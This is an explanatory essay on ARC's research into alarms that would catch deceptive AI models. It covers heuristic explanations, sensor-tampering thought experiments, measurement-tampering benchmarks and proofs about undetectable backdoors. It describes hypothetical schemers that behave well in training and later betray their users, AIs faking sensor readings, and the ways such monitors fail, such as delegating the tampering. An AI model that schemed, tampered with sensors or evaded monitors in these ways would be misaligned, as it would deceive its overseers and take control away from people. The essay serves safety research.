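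A deceptive model could pass a million tests because it recognised them as tests. If an estimate goes beyond the tested inputs only when something in the model's structure justifies it, those passes alone would not change the estimate for other inputs.

### Outliers among features

Eric Neyman, another ARC researcher, connected explanations to a more familiar kind of alarm in a December 2023 talk. Neyman's motivating example was a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball, but that learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to do so.

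Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, raised two objections to looking for outliers among the activations, the obvious way to catch such a trick from inside the model. First, a simple outlier detector treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some influence behaviour much more than others. It could flag an activation that has no effect on the output and miss a small change in one that determines the output. Second, it may work reasonably well only if the anomaly is a linear function (a weighted sum) of the activations.

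Neyman mentioned the product of three activations as an example of a feature that is not linear. Suppose three activations each take the value 1 or −1, and in the trusted set their product is always 1, so either all three are 1 or exactly one is. If these four combinations are equally common, each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. Now suppose the activations on a new input are 1, 1 and −1. Their product is −1, which never occurs in the trusted set, but each value and each pair of values does. A detector that uses only averages and pairwise correlations would therefore give this input the same score as every trusted one.

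As with triples of features, there are far too many products of three activations to monitor them all, and most new inputs will be unusual on some of them. Neyman wants to use the explanation to narrow them down. ARC would first search for a heuristic explanation of why the model does so well on the trusted set. The explanation would involve certain features of the activations, perhaps including that product. The detector would then check only those features for outliers.

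The detector would use the features to predict the reward that the model gets on the new input. Neyman wants to know whether the features are *sufficient* to predict the reward, since running the model would already give its exact value. If they predict a high reward and the model gets one, the model is succeeding for reasons already present in the trusted set. If the model gets a high reward that the features did not predict, the detector raises an alarm.

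This answers both objections but relies heavily on the explanation being complete. If the explanation missed a feature that the model uses on 2% of ordinary inputs, the prediction could fail on those inputs, and each failure would set off the alarm.

### Estimating behaviour from the weights

No algorithm can yet find explanations like these for a large model. In 2022, ARC thought there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible, by its own plan or any other. Its possible approaches involved learning features and then working backwards from them through the model. ARC hoped that in the cases where these approaches failed, every other method would fail too. For some computations, such as certain tests for prime numbers, there may be no efficient way to tell the mechanisms apart.

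In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation that is roughly no larger than the network. The explanation would be a formal object for an algorithm to use, and people might find it as hard to understand as the network.

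An explanation could contain the answer without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network, so the explanation cannot list the answers in advance. In a more practical version of the conjecture, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself. If the two amounts were equal, producing a model with an explanation would take twice as much compute as producing the model alone.

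*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a small probability. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew from the model's structure that the conditions were independent could multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the separate probabilities would take about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

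The largest experimental success so far is on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random weights and random inputs. Their method describes the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants, which are summary statistics. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

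Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the method can match the accuracy of sampling in less time, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments on networks with a standard activation function, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that it often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised it for the hardware.

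The advantage was greater for rare events. Drawing *N* samples is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/*N*. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower to within 30% of the true value.

These results are relevant to the alarm because in 2022 ARC had been trying to detect backdoors in cases where covariances were enough to predict how a model's output varies. But a random network contains no learned mechanisms to tell apart. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. ARC hopes to give the method some form of advice about which cumulants to track, and to update that advice after every training step. It compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the much harder inductive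 step. ARC has also launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard it is to explain trained networks, even very small ones. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

The model for sequences of two numbers has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. From the weights, the researchers worked out that it goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal, and they could estimate its error rate with a few calculations. To check whether they fully understood the model, they added up the coincidences their explanation relied on, including the signs of the weights and a near-equality between two coefficients. The total was about 40 bits. ARC counts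 a model as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model, a standard that 40 bits plausibly met.

The largest model that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters and handles sequences of three numbers. A model for sequences of ten has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number before the most recent one. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the errors in the approximations build up. Although the researchers could build a better model by hand, they could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy.

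The proposed alarm needs an explanation that covers nearly all of the behaviour, so identifying a third of the neurons in a tiny model is not enough, even though it is progress for many other purposes.

### Facts about the world

A language model poses an additional problem, because its behaviour also depends on facts about the world. It continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in the training text, and analysing the weights will not reveal why they do. An explanation therefore has to assume some facts of this kind. But if it may also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it will be useless for detecting deception.

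On its blog, ARC draws attention to posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about this and other obstacles. Until 2025, ARC expected to explain only part of what a model does. It needed a rule to direct that effort towards anything that might hide deception, but nobody knew how to write one.

ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needed one. It now aims for a single explanation, with about as many parameters as the model, that captures everything the model has learned. An estimator could use this explanation to answer typical questions about the model, spending more computation when it needed finer detail. ARC would still learn facts about the world from data, but it would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC expects its method to derive good behaviour from the model's workings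 rather than assume it.

The answer is reasonable, but ARC has not tested it and does not plan to until it can explain networks in settings that involve no outside data. ARC acknowledges that it also makes explanations harder to find, since the explanation now has to cover everything the model has learned.

### ARC's programme in late 2026

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, describes its programme as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, and ARC hopes that gradient descent, the method that trains networks, can also find explanations for their behaviour. Christiano thinks this is less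 likely than not.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He says that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. He also told a reader that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the *AlgZoo* models would be a huge milestone.

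The alarm is now a lower priority for ARC. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme and says it is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer doubts that anyone at ARC can explain in detail how it would work. ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

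The same estimates might still provide a different kind of alarm. Christiano suggests using an estimator to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated the current situation. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. It would not rise if the model could also deceive the investigators. Christiano writes that in such cases ARC would have to return to the causes behind what people observe.

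## Can such an alarm tell a harmless new situation from a harmful new mechanism?

Suppose ARC had the explanations it wants and its alarm worked as intended. The alarm would still have to cope with an AI that protects the diamond in a way nobody has seen before. Christiano described this problem for ARC in 2022. In the example, a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate sits underneath it. Both might look normal for any of three reasons:

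1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
2. Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
3. A robber takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors.

In Christiano's graph of causes, a quiet night and a clever defence both lead to "the diamond is safe", which leads to the two normal readings. Tampering leads directly to those readings.

If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the fact that nobody tries to steal the diamond explains all of the trusted behaviour by itself. That fact doesn't explain why the diamond appears safe when the AI first stops a thief or when the readings are faked, so the alarm goes off in both cases. No choice of ε, the procedure's allowance for bad reasons, separates the two cases, because neither stopping a thief nor faking readings contributes anything to the trusted behaviour.

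ARC considers this more severe than the false alarms on ordinary inputs, and better tools could make it worse. A method precise enough to tell tampering from a defence may also tell a defence from a night when nothing happens, and so flag the defence as an anomaly.

### Nanobots and drills

A developer could add attempted thefts to the trusted set until locked doors and guards become familiar, but the set will always lack some defence. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, gives an extreme case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots that have grabbed the diamond, which falls back into place without leaving the vault. The trusted set contains no nanobots. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could define the "usual" reason for the diamond staying in the vault so that this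 defence counts and tampering with the cameras does not.

Others at ARC agreed that an alarm based only on a set of examples would sometimes flag a harmless event like this one. Matolcsi expected false alarms constantly, whenever a robber used a slightly different type of drill, while others expected them only for stranger events. Matolcsi doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, because ARC had no working algorithm and no idea what one would look like.

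The optimists can point to Xu's remark to Filan that models usually cope with new inputs, probably because they have learned reasoning that applies to many cases. A model that correctly predicts that an unfamiliar drill won't get through a steel door is probably relying on something general about drills and steel, which also applied to the drills in the trusted set. An alarm that tracked this general mechanism would not go off. But if the explanation described every type of drill separately, the new drill would set off the alarm. The argument is weaker for the nanobots, because stopping them may take reasoning that no trusted case required.

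Filan offered a similar case, in which an AI that only ever built walls in training must beat the devil at chess to keep the diamond. Xu accepted that this was probably a different mechanism. One could insist that the AI is still doing what it always does, reasoning about how to protect the diamond. Filan worried that, under a description that general, a model that is always waiting for its chance to take over is also doing the same thing every day.

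### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi applies this worry to a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only so that it can gain power later. A schemer does everything for one reason, to gain power in the long run. That reason usually leads it to help its users and one day leads it to betray them. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to include the nanobot defence may well include the betrayal, and a narrower one brings back the false alarms.

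Christiano hoped that the betrayal would still show up as a different mechanism, because the decision to answer honestly is constant throughout training and then changes. ARC's example is a model whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts videos accurately during training so that it survives, and gives false answers after deployment to help a robot rebellion.

Christiano expects the same of a model with no hidden goal. This model predicts honestly but suspects it is in a simulation built by someone who wants to influence predictors like it. Its predictions are reasonable until a critical moment, when it concludes that the builder is likely to interfere and predicts accordingly.

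This answers Matolcsi only if the alarm goes off when something that was constant in training changes, as it does under Xu's rule for the model that waits until day 50. But training never included nanobots either. If the explanation of why the diamond stayed put relies on their absence, the rule flags the nanobot defence as well as the betrayal. Exempting some constants from the rule would require a way to choose them that doesn't also exempt the schemer's belief that it can't get away with a betrayal yet.

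Matolcsi points out that a schemer may not have been consistently honest during training. It could have carried out small acts of subversion that nobody noticed, in which case a later betrayal would not be entirely unprecedented. A larger and more varied trusted set is the obvious way to reduce false alarms, but it is also more likely to contain such acts. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to assemble a set that is both diverse enough and clean enough.

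Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be a line separating betrayal from harmless novelty. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect that a betrayal will look different from training, but no reason to expect that harmless novelty will look like training. ARC and others have suggested several ways to fill this gap.

### Two sensors

Xu suggested monitoring only part of the chain of causes. The alarm would check that the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, but not why the diamond is in the vault.

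One way to do this would be to leave the AI's planning out of the monitoring. Suppose one system proposes an action, a second predicts what the cameras will show afterwards, and a third checks whether the picture contains a diamond. An alarm on only the second and third would ignore how the AI came up with its chess moves. Filan objected that in a single trained network, somebody would first have to find where planning ends and prediction begins, which is much like the original problem of finding mechanisms. Xu conceded that this version wasn't particularly plausible. Even without monitoring the planning, the alarm might go off, because the prediction that a chess game will save the diamond is also new.

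Using two sensors gives a better way to choose which event in the causal chain counts as the normal reason for a reading. With only a camera, any event leading to the picture could count, and nothing singles out the diamond. With a camera and a pressure plate, one can trace both readings back to their most recent common cause. That cause is the diamond being safe, both on a quiet night and when a defence stops a thief, but not when a robber tampers with each sensor.

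| Why both sensors look normal | Alarm on the whole history | Alarm on the point where the histories meet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | Quiet | Quiet |
| A new defence stops the thief | Goes off | Quiet |
| A robber tampers with both sensors | Goes off | Goes off |

To build this alarm, ARC adds a condition to its earlier procedure, which looks for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the new result. Here the result is that both sensors look normal at once, and the added condition is that the sub-explanation must account for each reading separately. The alarm goes off if a plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for each reading but not for the two together.

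This sounds absurd, as Xu admitted, because if each sensor looks normal then obviously both do. A small calculation shows how it could work. Let *d* be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone. Let *a* be 1 if somebody fakes the camera picture of a missing diamond, and *b* be 1 if somebody fakes the plate reading. The camera then shows *d* + *a*, the plate shows *d* + *b*, and both look normal when the product is 1:

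(*d* + *a*)(*d* + *b*) = *d*² + *db* + *ad* + *ab*

As with Xu's camera and scale, a sub-explanation has to keep *d*², the term for a real diamond, but it may drop *ab*, the term for two false readings occurring together. If the AI stops a thief with a new defence, *d* is 1, the remaining terms give the correct product, and the alarm does not go off. If a robber fakes both readings, *d* is 0 while *a* and *b* are 1. The sub-explanation still gives the correct value for each reading, but without *ab* it gives a product of 0 instead of 1, so the alarm goes off.

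Filan wondered whether a very capable AI would defeat this, because if it decides to fake both readings, that decision is a single cause of both. Xu replied, with some hesitation, that a decision isn't enough to explain a reading, because the AI still has to manipulate each sensor. The formula supports Xu. Even if *a* and *b* have a common cause, a sub-explanation can drop *ab*, because the trusted behaviour never depended on *ab*.

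The trusted behaviour never depended on the new defence either. The alarm stays silent only because the defence acts through *d*. Suppose the explanation replaced *d* with its causes, *q* + *k*, where *q* stands for a quiet night and *k* for a clever defence. Then *d*² would contain the term *k*², a sub-explanation could drop that term just as it drops *ab*, and the alarm would flag the defence. The method therefore works only if the model represents the diamond's safety as one quantity, whatever its cause, and the explanation does not split that quantity up.

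The two readings may also share a cause other than the real diamond. A replica with the right look and weight would produce both through a single object on the plate, much as the diamond does. Christiano notes that the real world offers a far richer set of relationships than two sensors do. A third sensor for hardness, for example, would rule out some replicas.

Xu illustrated how the method could steer an AI's choice of plan. A robber is coming, and the AI can flip any of five levers for $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor show a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other. A search for the cheapest way to make both sensors show a diamond will choose the fourth and fifth levers, for $2. If the AI also has to pass the two-sensor test, the cheapest plan is the wall, for $3.

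In all these examples the diamond stands for people being alive and well, and in practice some of the sensors will be people. Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center describes a version in which the sensor is the user's later judgement. An AI could make that judgement favourable either by improving the world or by influencing the user.

Filan raised a more benign case, in which an AI keeps the people who watch the cameras healthy and attentive. This might set off the alarm by changing how often their reports agree. Xu wasn't sure of the answer but suggested that humans make any improvements to the sensors, and make them slowly. If somebody adds a sixth camera, the alarm ignores it until people have used the other five to check a new trusted set that includes it. This doesn't work if somebody replaces all the cameras at once.

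Methods that use only the sensor readings would do badly against a robber like this one. Suhr and colleagues, for example, prefer the explanation that requires the fewest failures, so if a robber faked ten sensors perfectly, they would conclude that nothing happened. ARC's method examines the internals of a model that predicts the readings, and that model may represent the tampering.

In 2022, Christiano thought the two-sensor method was plausible for the simple explanations ARC was working with, but mostly put it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations would work. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers train models on the causes of what they observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

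### Deleting parts of a plan

Another proposal relies on incomplete tampering tending to be detectable. Suppose a powerful predictor takes a situation and a plan, written in a code people can't read, and predicts what each camera will show. Deleting part of an honest plan, such as the step that locks the door, may let the predicted thief get away with the diamond, and then every camera shows an empty vault. If the plan is to fake two camera pictures, deleting part of it may leave one camera showing the diamond while the other shows that it is gone. The alarm goes off if any subset of the plan's steps leads to contradictory pictures.

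This test handles harmless novelty well. Half a swarm of defending nanobots either saves the diamond or loses it, and in both cases the camera footage matches what happened. The test also needs no trusted set, so nobody has to decide how broad "the usual reason" is. Matolcsi calls the idea clever but has several doubts.

One problem is the amount of computation, because a plan with 40 steps has about a trillion subsets. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this and expects an efficient search to exist, which seems right for simple tampering. If each of two fake pictures depends on 20 steps of its own, removing any single step spoils one picture and leaves the other, so 40 predictions are more than enough. If every step had a backup, the search would have to remove steps in pairs, but that still takes only 780 predictions.

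Delegation is a more serious problem. An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. These helpers would fake every picture, and deleting the step that hires or builds them would leave all the cameras untouched. Deleting parts of this plan is therefore no more likely to produce a contradiction than deleting parts of an honest one.

Matolcsi heard a suggestion at ARC to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation of why the plan works would include "the hired people will tamper with the first camera" and "the hired people will tamper with the second camera", and deleting one of these would make the predicted pictures contradict each other. But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as "gravity is constant". Matolcsi has no idea whether deleting that would also produce a contradiction, and no one will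 know until ARC can say what it means to delete part of an explanation.

The explanation that the hired people "do what the AI pays them to do" fits an honest guard as well as a hired tamperer, so it doesn't show whether they reach the goal by legitimate means. In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), ARC agreed that an AI that builds another AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned, and said that it offers no guarantee about such successors. It hopes to give better alignment techniques to AI researchers as well as human ones. This is a reasonable limit for a research programme, but it leaves a gap in the test when an AI delegates its work.

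The test also fails when an enemy tampers with the sensors. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake both camera pictures, while an honest AI protects the diamond and both cameras. If we delete the steps that protect the diamond and the second camera, the first camera shows an empty vault and the second shows a faked diamond, so the alarm flags the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. The weakness is important because people will most want an AI guard when somebody is trying to fool the sensors.

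Matolcsi also thought the proposal was only weakly linked to the rest of ARC's programme. If the plan were in English, anybody could delete half the sentences and see how the predictions changed, without a theory of explanation. If the plan were unreadable, researchers could still try crude deletions, or add noise to an AI's activations and watch for signs of deception. Matolcsi considers such experiments, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", very promising, but acknowledges that this account of the proposal, with its focus on deleting actions, may be a straw man.

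### Experiments with faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested techniques related to both proposals. The researchers built four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of one underlying fact. The measurements always match the fact in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones they sometimes all look good although the fact is false. The untrusted examples also include many honest cases unlike anything in the trusted set. Each technique was scored on how well it separated these honest cases from the faked ones. An alarm that reacted equally to everything unfamiliar would score 0.5.

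One set consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the protector rewrites the code that reports the shine and the description. The robber then removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, so all three measurements look good. In an honest but more complicated program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass, the robber takes it, and the diamond stays.

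In one technique, the researchers trained a probe to tell untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted examples, hoping that it would also react to tampering that had succeeded completely. Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, is closer to the two-sensor method. It leaves out some of the untrusted data when training the model to predict whether all the measurements look good, in the hope that the model will base this prediction on the diamond and not on the tampering.

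On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Another set contains GPT-4-written stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditors. The probe for contradictions did best on these stories but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On a third set, about properties of edited texts, the probe for contradictions again beat the baselines but fell far short of a probe trained on the true answers. On the last set, about whether computer programs are correct, no technique beat the simplest baselines.

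The two sets with the weaker results contain no cases where a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence. That fits the reasoning behind the deletion test, but Roger and colleagues were unsure whether the lack of such cases caused the weaker results. Their models also predicted the measurements in those sets less accurately.

Roger and colleagues also trained a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones in which every measurement looked good. Honest and faked cases are both unfamiliar, so the probe can separate them only if the faked ones are more unfamiliar. It beat the simple baselines on the stories and the edited texts, so in these tests how unfamiliar a case was did carry some information about tampering. But the researchers wrote the tampering themselves, and no AI was trying to make its tampering look ordinary. The models were also small by today's standards, at 350 million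 to 7 billion parameters.

### A slow model as the standard

ARC has often worked on a special case, which Matolcsi calls safe distillation, where the definition of an anomaly is at least clear. A developer has a trusted but slow model that reasons at great length. The developer trains a faster model to do the same tasks but worries that the faster model may be a schemer. An anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one would not have done, and the detector has to find such cases in about the time the fast model takes.

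The definition handles harmless novelty. If the slow model would also have fought the nanobots with its own swarm, that defence counts as normal. But the definition works best when each question has one safe answer, and Matolcsi assumes for simplicity that both models answer yes or no. If many plans would protect the diamond, two honest models may choose different ones, so a disagreement no longer shows that something is wrong.

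Running the slow model on every request would defeat the purpose of having a fast one, and running it on a random 1% of requests would give only a 1% chance of catching a single betrayal. The detector therefore has to predict the slow model's answer without running it. This may be possible in principle, because the fast model learned to solve the same problems, so the right parts of it should contain enough information.

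Nobody knows how the slow model would help to find those parts. ARC's vague plan, as Matolcsi understood it, was to match circuits that play equivalent roles in the two models. Matolcsi is very pessimistic about this and gives chess as the extreme case. The slow model could be the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move in exponential time by working through every possible continuation. A good chess network often chooses the same moves, but it is hard to imagine which of its activations would correspond to which part of that search. A detector would need such a correspondence to notice when the network plays badly on purpose.

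More realistic cases don't look much easier. The fast model might answer in a single pass while the slow one writes out a long chain of thought, searches the web and consults people. Whether the two models agree then depends partly on what is on the web, and no analysis of their weights can explain that.

ARC's newer goal of explaining everything in a purely computational system would cover chess. In its 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC expects to calculate from a model's weights how much losing a queen lowers the model's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a number of games. The agreement between a chess network and minimax is also a purely computational fact, so ARC is now committed to the view that this agreement has an explanation. Even if an explanation exists, it may not match parts of the network to parts of minimax in a way that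 a fast detector could use. Matolcsi concluded that assuming a slow trusted model doesn't help much, and that ARC would have to solve the general problem anyway.

### Reviewing everything new

If people can review what the alarm flags, it may not need to recognise harmless novelty. In a simple procedure Xu described to Filan, the developer lists every mechanism that was active in training and flags everything else. People then inspect each flagged case. If it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the list, and if it is a betrayal, they take the model offline and retrain it. The nanobot defence sets off the alarm once, and after it has been reviewed, similar defences can pass.

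ARC also points out that an AI under such restrictions could still be very useful. It might protect the diamond in ways no human could understand, as long as the diamond appears on camera through the same mechanism as before. How useful the AI could be depends on how its reasoning is organised.

The procedure suits situations where the world changes slowly and the AI rarely has to do anything people don't understand. It requires more review the more often the alarm goes off, so the disagreement over drills matters here too. Xu hoped the procedure would catch models that switch suddenly from good behaviour to betrayal, but expected it to be much less useful for finding out what a model knows about tampered sensors. In 2023, Xu thought that probably none of ARC's approach would work, but that if any of it did, ARC would also solve the problem of harmless novelty.

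Christiano names two situations in which review isn't enough. In the first, even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. Xu's example of a meteor heading for Earth fits here, because the AI has to do something unprecedented to deflect it and there may be no time to study the plan. In the second, people can't tell whether the AI did anything wrong, however long they study the flagged case.

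## Are there mechanisms that no efficient test can tell apart?

The two-sensor method and human review both assume that an alarm can detect the difference between tampering and the normal case. But a model might arrive at the same prediction in two quite different ways, and there may be no practical calculation that reveals which one it used. In 2022, ARC hoped to show that this never happens. It conjectured that for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms, there is an efficient test that tells them apart, meaning one that needs only a reasonable amount of computation.

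In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The hardest case he knew of comes from number theory.

### A composite number that passes for a prime

The Fermat test checks whether a very large number is prime without searching for its divisors, which would take far too long. To test a number *n*, we pick a random smaller number *a*, called the base, and divide *aⁿ* by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. A prime passes for every base, and almost every composite number fails within a few tries.

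The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, yet it passes the test for every base *a*. For any prime *p* that does not divide *a*, the power *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So when *a*^560 is divided by any of these primes that does not divide *a*, the remainder is 1, and *a*^561 leaves the same remainder as *a*. If one of the primes divides *a*, then *a*^561 and *a* both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by it. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide *a*^561 − *a*, and their product, 561, does too.

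A prime *n* passes for a simpler reason, since its only prime factor is *n* itself and *n* − 1 divides itself. Composite numbers that pass for every base are called Carmichael numbers, and they must meet this divisibility condition for several prime factors at once. UC Davis' *Number Theory* lists only six below 7,000, a range that contains 900 primes. *Probability a number is prime* (2010) notes that anyone testing large numbers is extremely unlikely to encounter one by accident.

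A deliberate search can still find a Carmichael number. A program that looks for the smallest multiple of 3 above 3 that passes the Fermat test for every base will return 561, because no prime qualifies. Christiano worries that any extra requirement that is rare among primes and common among composites will push a search towards Carmichael numbers.

The Miller-Rabin test catches them by checking the intermediate steps in computing *a*^(*n* − 1). Since 560 is 35 × 16, we can start from 2^35 and square repeatedly to get 2^70, 2^140, 2^280 and 2^560. When a squaring first gives a remainder of 1, the remainder before it is a square root of 1. For a prime *n*, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and *n* − 1.

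| Number tested with base 2 | Remainders as the exponent doubles | Last remainder before the first 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 32, 40, 1, 1 | 40, which is *n* − 1 | Passes |
| 561 | 263, 166, 67, 1, 1 | 67 | Composite |

Dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 2^280 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is composite.

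### A predictor with only the weak test

Christiano draws an analogy with a model that predicts what sensors will show. A number passing the Fermat test corresponds to a prediction that the diamond appears safe. A prime number corresponds to the diamond being safe, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering with the sensors. If training produced a predictor that contained only a weak test like Fermat's, an AI searching for plans that look good could choose one that tampers with the sensors, and nothing in the predictor would distinguish that plan from one that keeps the diamond safe.

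Reading the intermediate values doesn't necessarily help. One standard way of calculating 2^561 for the Fermat test goes through 2^140 and 2^280, so the remainders 67 and 1 appear. But 67 is not unusual in itself and matters only because its square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. Even if a monitor recorded every value, its designer would still need to know to check this relationship.

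Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found strong primality tests in the 1970s. The strong tests are somewhat more complicated, so gradient descent might learn the weak test long before it could learn a strong one. Christiano would like an automatic way to strengthen a test using less extra information than the original test contains, perhaps by specifying which parts of it to randomize.

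This looks most plausible for a test called AKS, which replaces the base *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unknown. If *n* is prime, (*a* + *X*)ⁿ and *a* + *X*ⁿ agree once each coefficient is reduced to its remainder on division by *n*. For 561 they differ. With *a* = 1, for example, the coefficient of *X*³ leaves a remainder of 187 instead of 0. But to turn the Fermat test into AKS, a general recipe would have to rediscover something important about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano called a tall order.

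A predictor in this position could not honestly report tampering, because in some sense it would not "know" about it. Christiano found the situation extremely weird and accepted that some people might not call it an alignment failure. But the AI would be carrying out competent plans that took power away from people, and Christiano thought the concept of knowledge was too vague to justify dismissing the problem.

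### Evidence for and against

The main evidence for the conjecture was that Christiano could not name a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient test to tell them apart. Primality came closest, but strong tests exist for it. It would also be odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output yet remain undetectable.

Known examples weaken that last intuition. Suppose a company wants to give each worker a different job. It makes a table of workers and jobs, with a random number where a worker can do a job and a zero where they can't. Each term in the table's determinant corresponds to one way of assigning all the jobs. A nonzero determinant therefore shows that a full assignment exists but not which assignment works, so the output depends on a structure that the calculation never makes explicit.

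The conjecture also covers every possible circuit, including those that encode problems in number theory or simulate physical systems. Christiano had never seen a claim quite like it and thought it was probably false. Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for the conjecture, partly because such counterexamples are hard to find and partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms", so defenders can always change which mechanisms count as distinct. Even for 561, they could argue that primes and Carmichael numbers pass for the same reason, since one condition covers both: *n* passes for every base exactly when no prime divides it twice and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*.

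### What researchers have proved about backdoors

Planted backdoors allow a more precise version of the question. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function, *f*\*, that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from *f* on only a tiny share of inputs.
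4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the whole function. The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a backdoored function and remove the backdoor, and the two cases would look alike.

A defender with unlimited computing power can usually win by repeatedly learning the function from scratch, each time from a small random sample of its answers, and taking a majority vote on what the answer should be. This works because small samples rarely contain an input that the attacker changed. Its accuracy depends on the variety of functions available to the attacker, which researchers measure by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If the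 VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in a million, the defender's error rate is provably at most about 1.5%.

Christiano and colleagues proved that no defender with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing if the attacker can use any circuit of polynomial size. The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

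In the attack, *f* uses a secret key to produce bits that look random. *f*\* contains a damaged copy of the key, which produces the same bits on every input except the trigger, where it gives no clue to the correct bit. The attacker stores the wrong bit for the trigger and scrambles the whole circuit, which hides the special case. Without the original key, the wrong bit looks as random as the right one.

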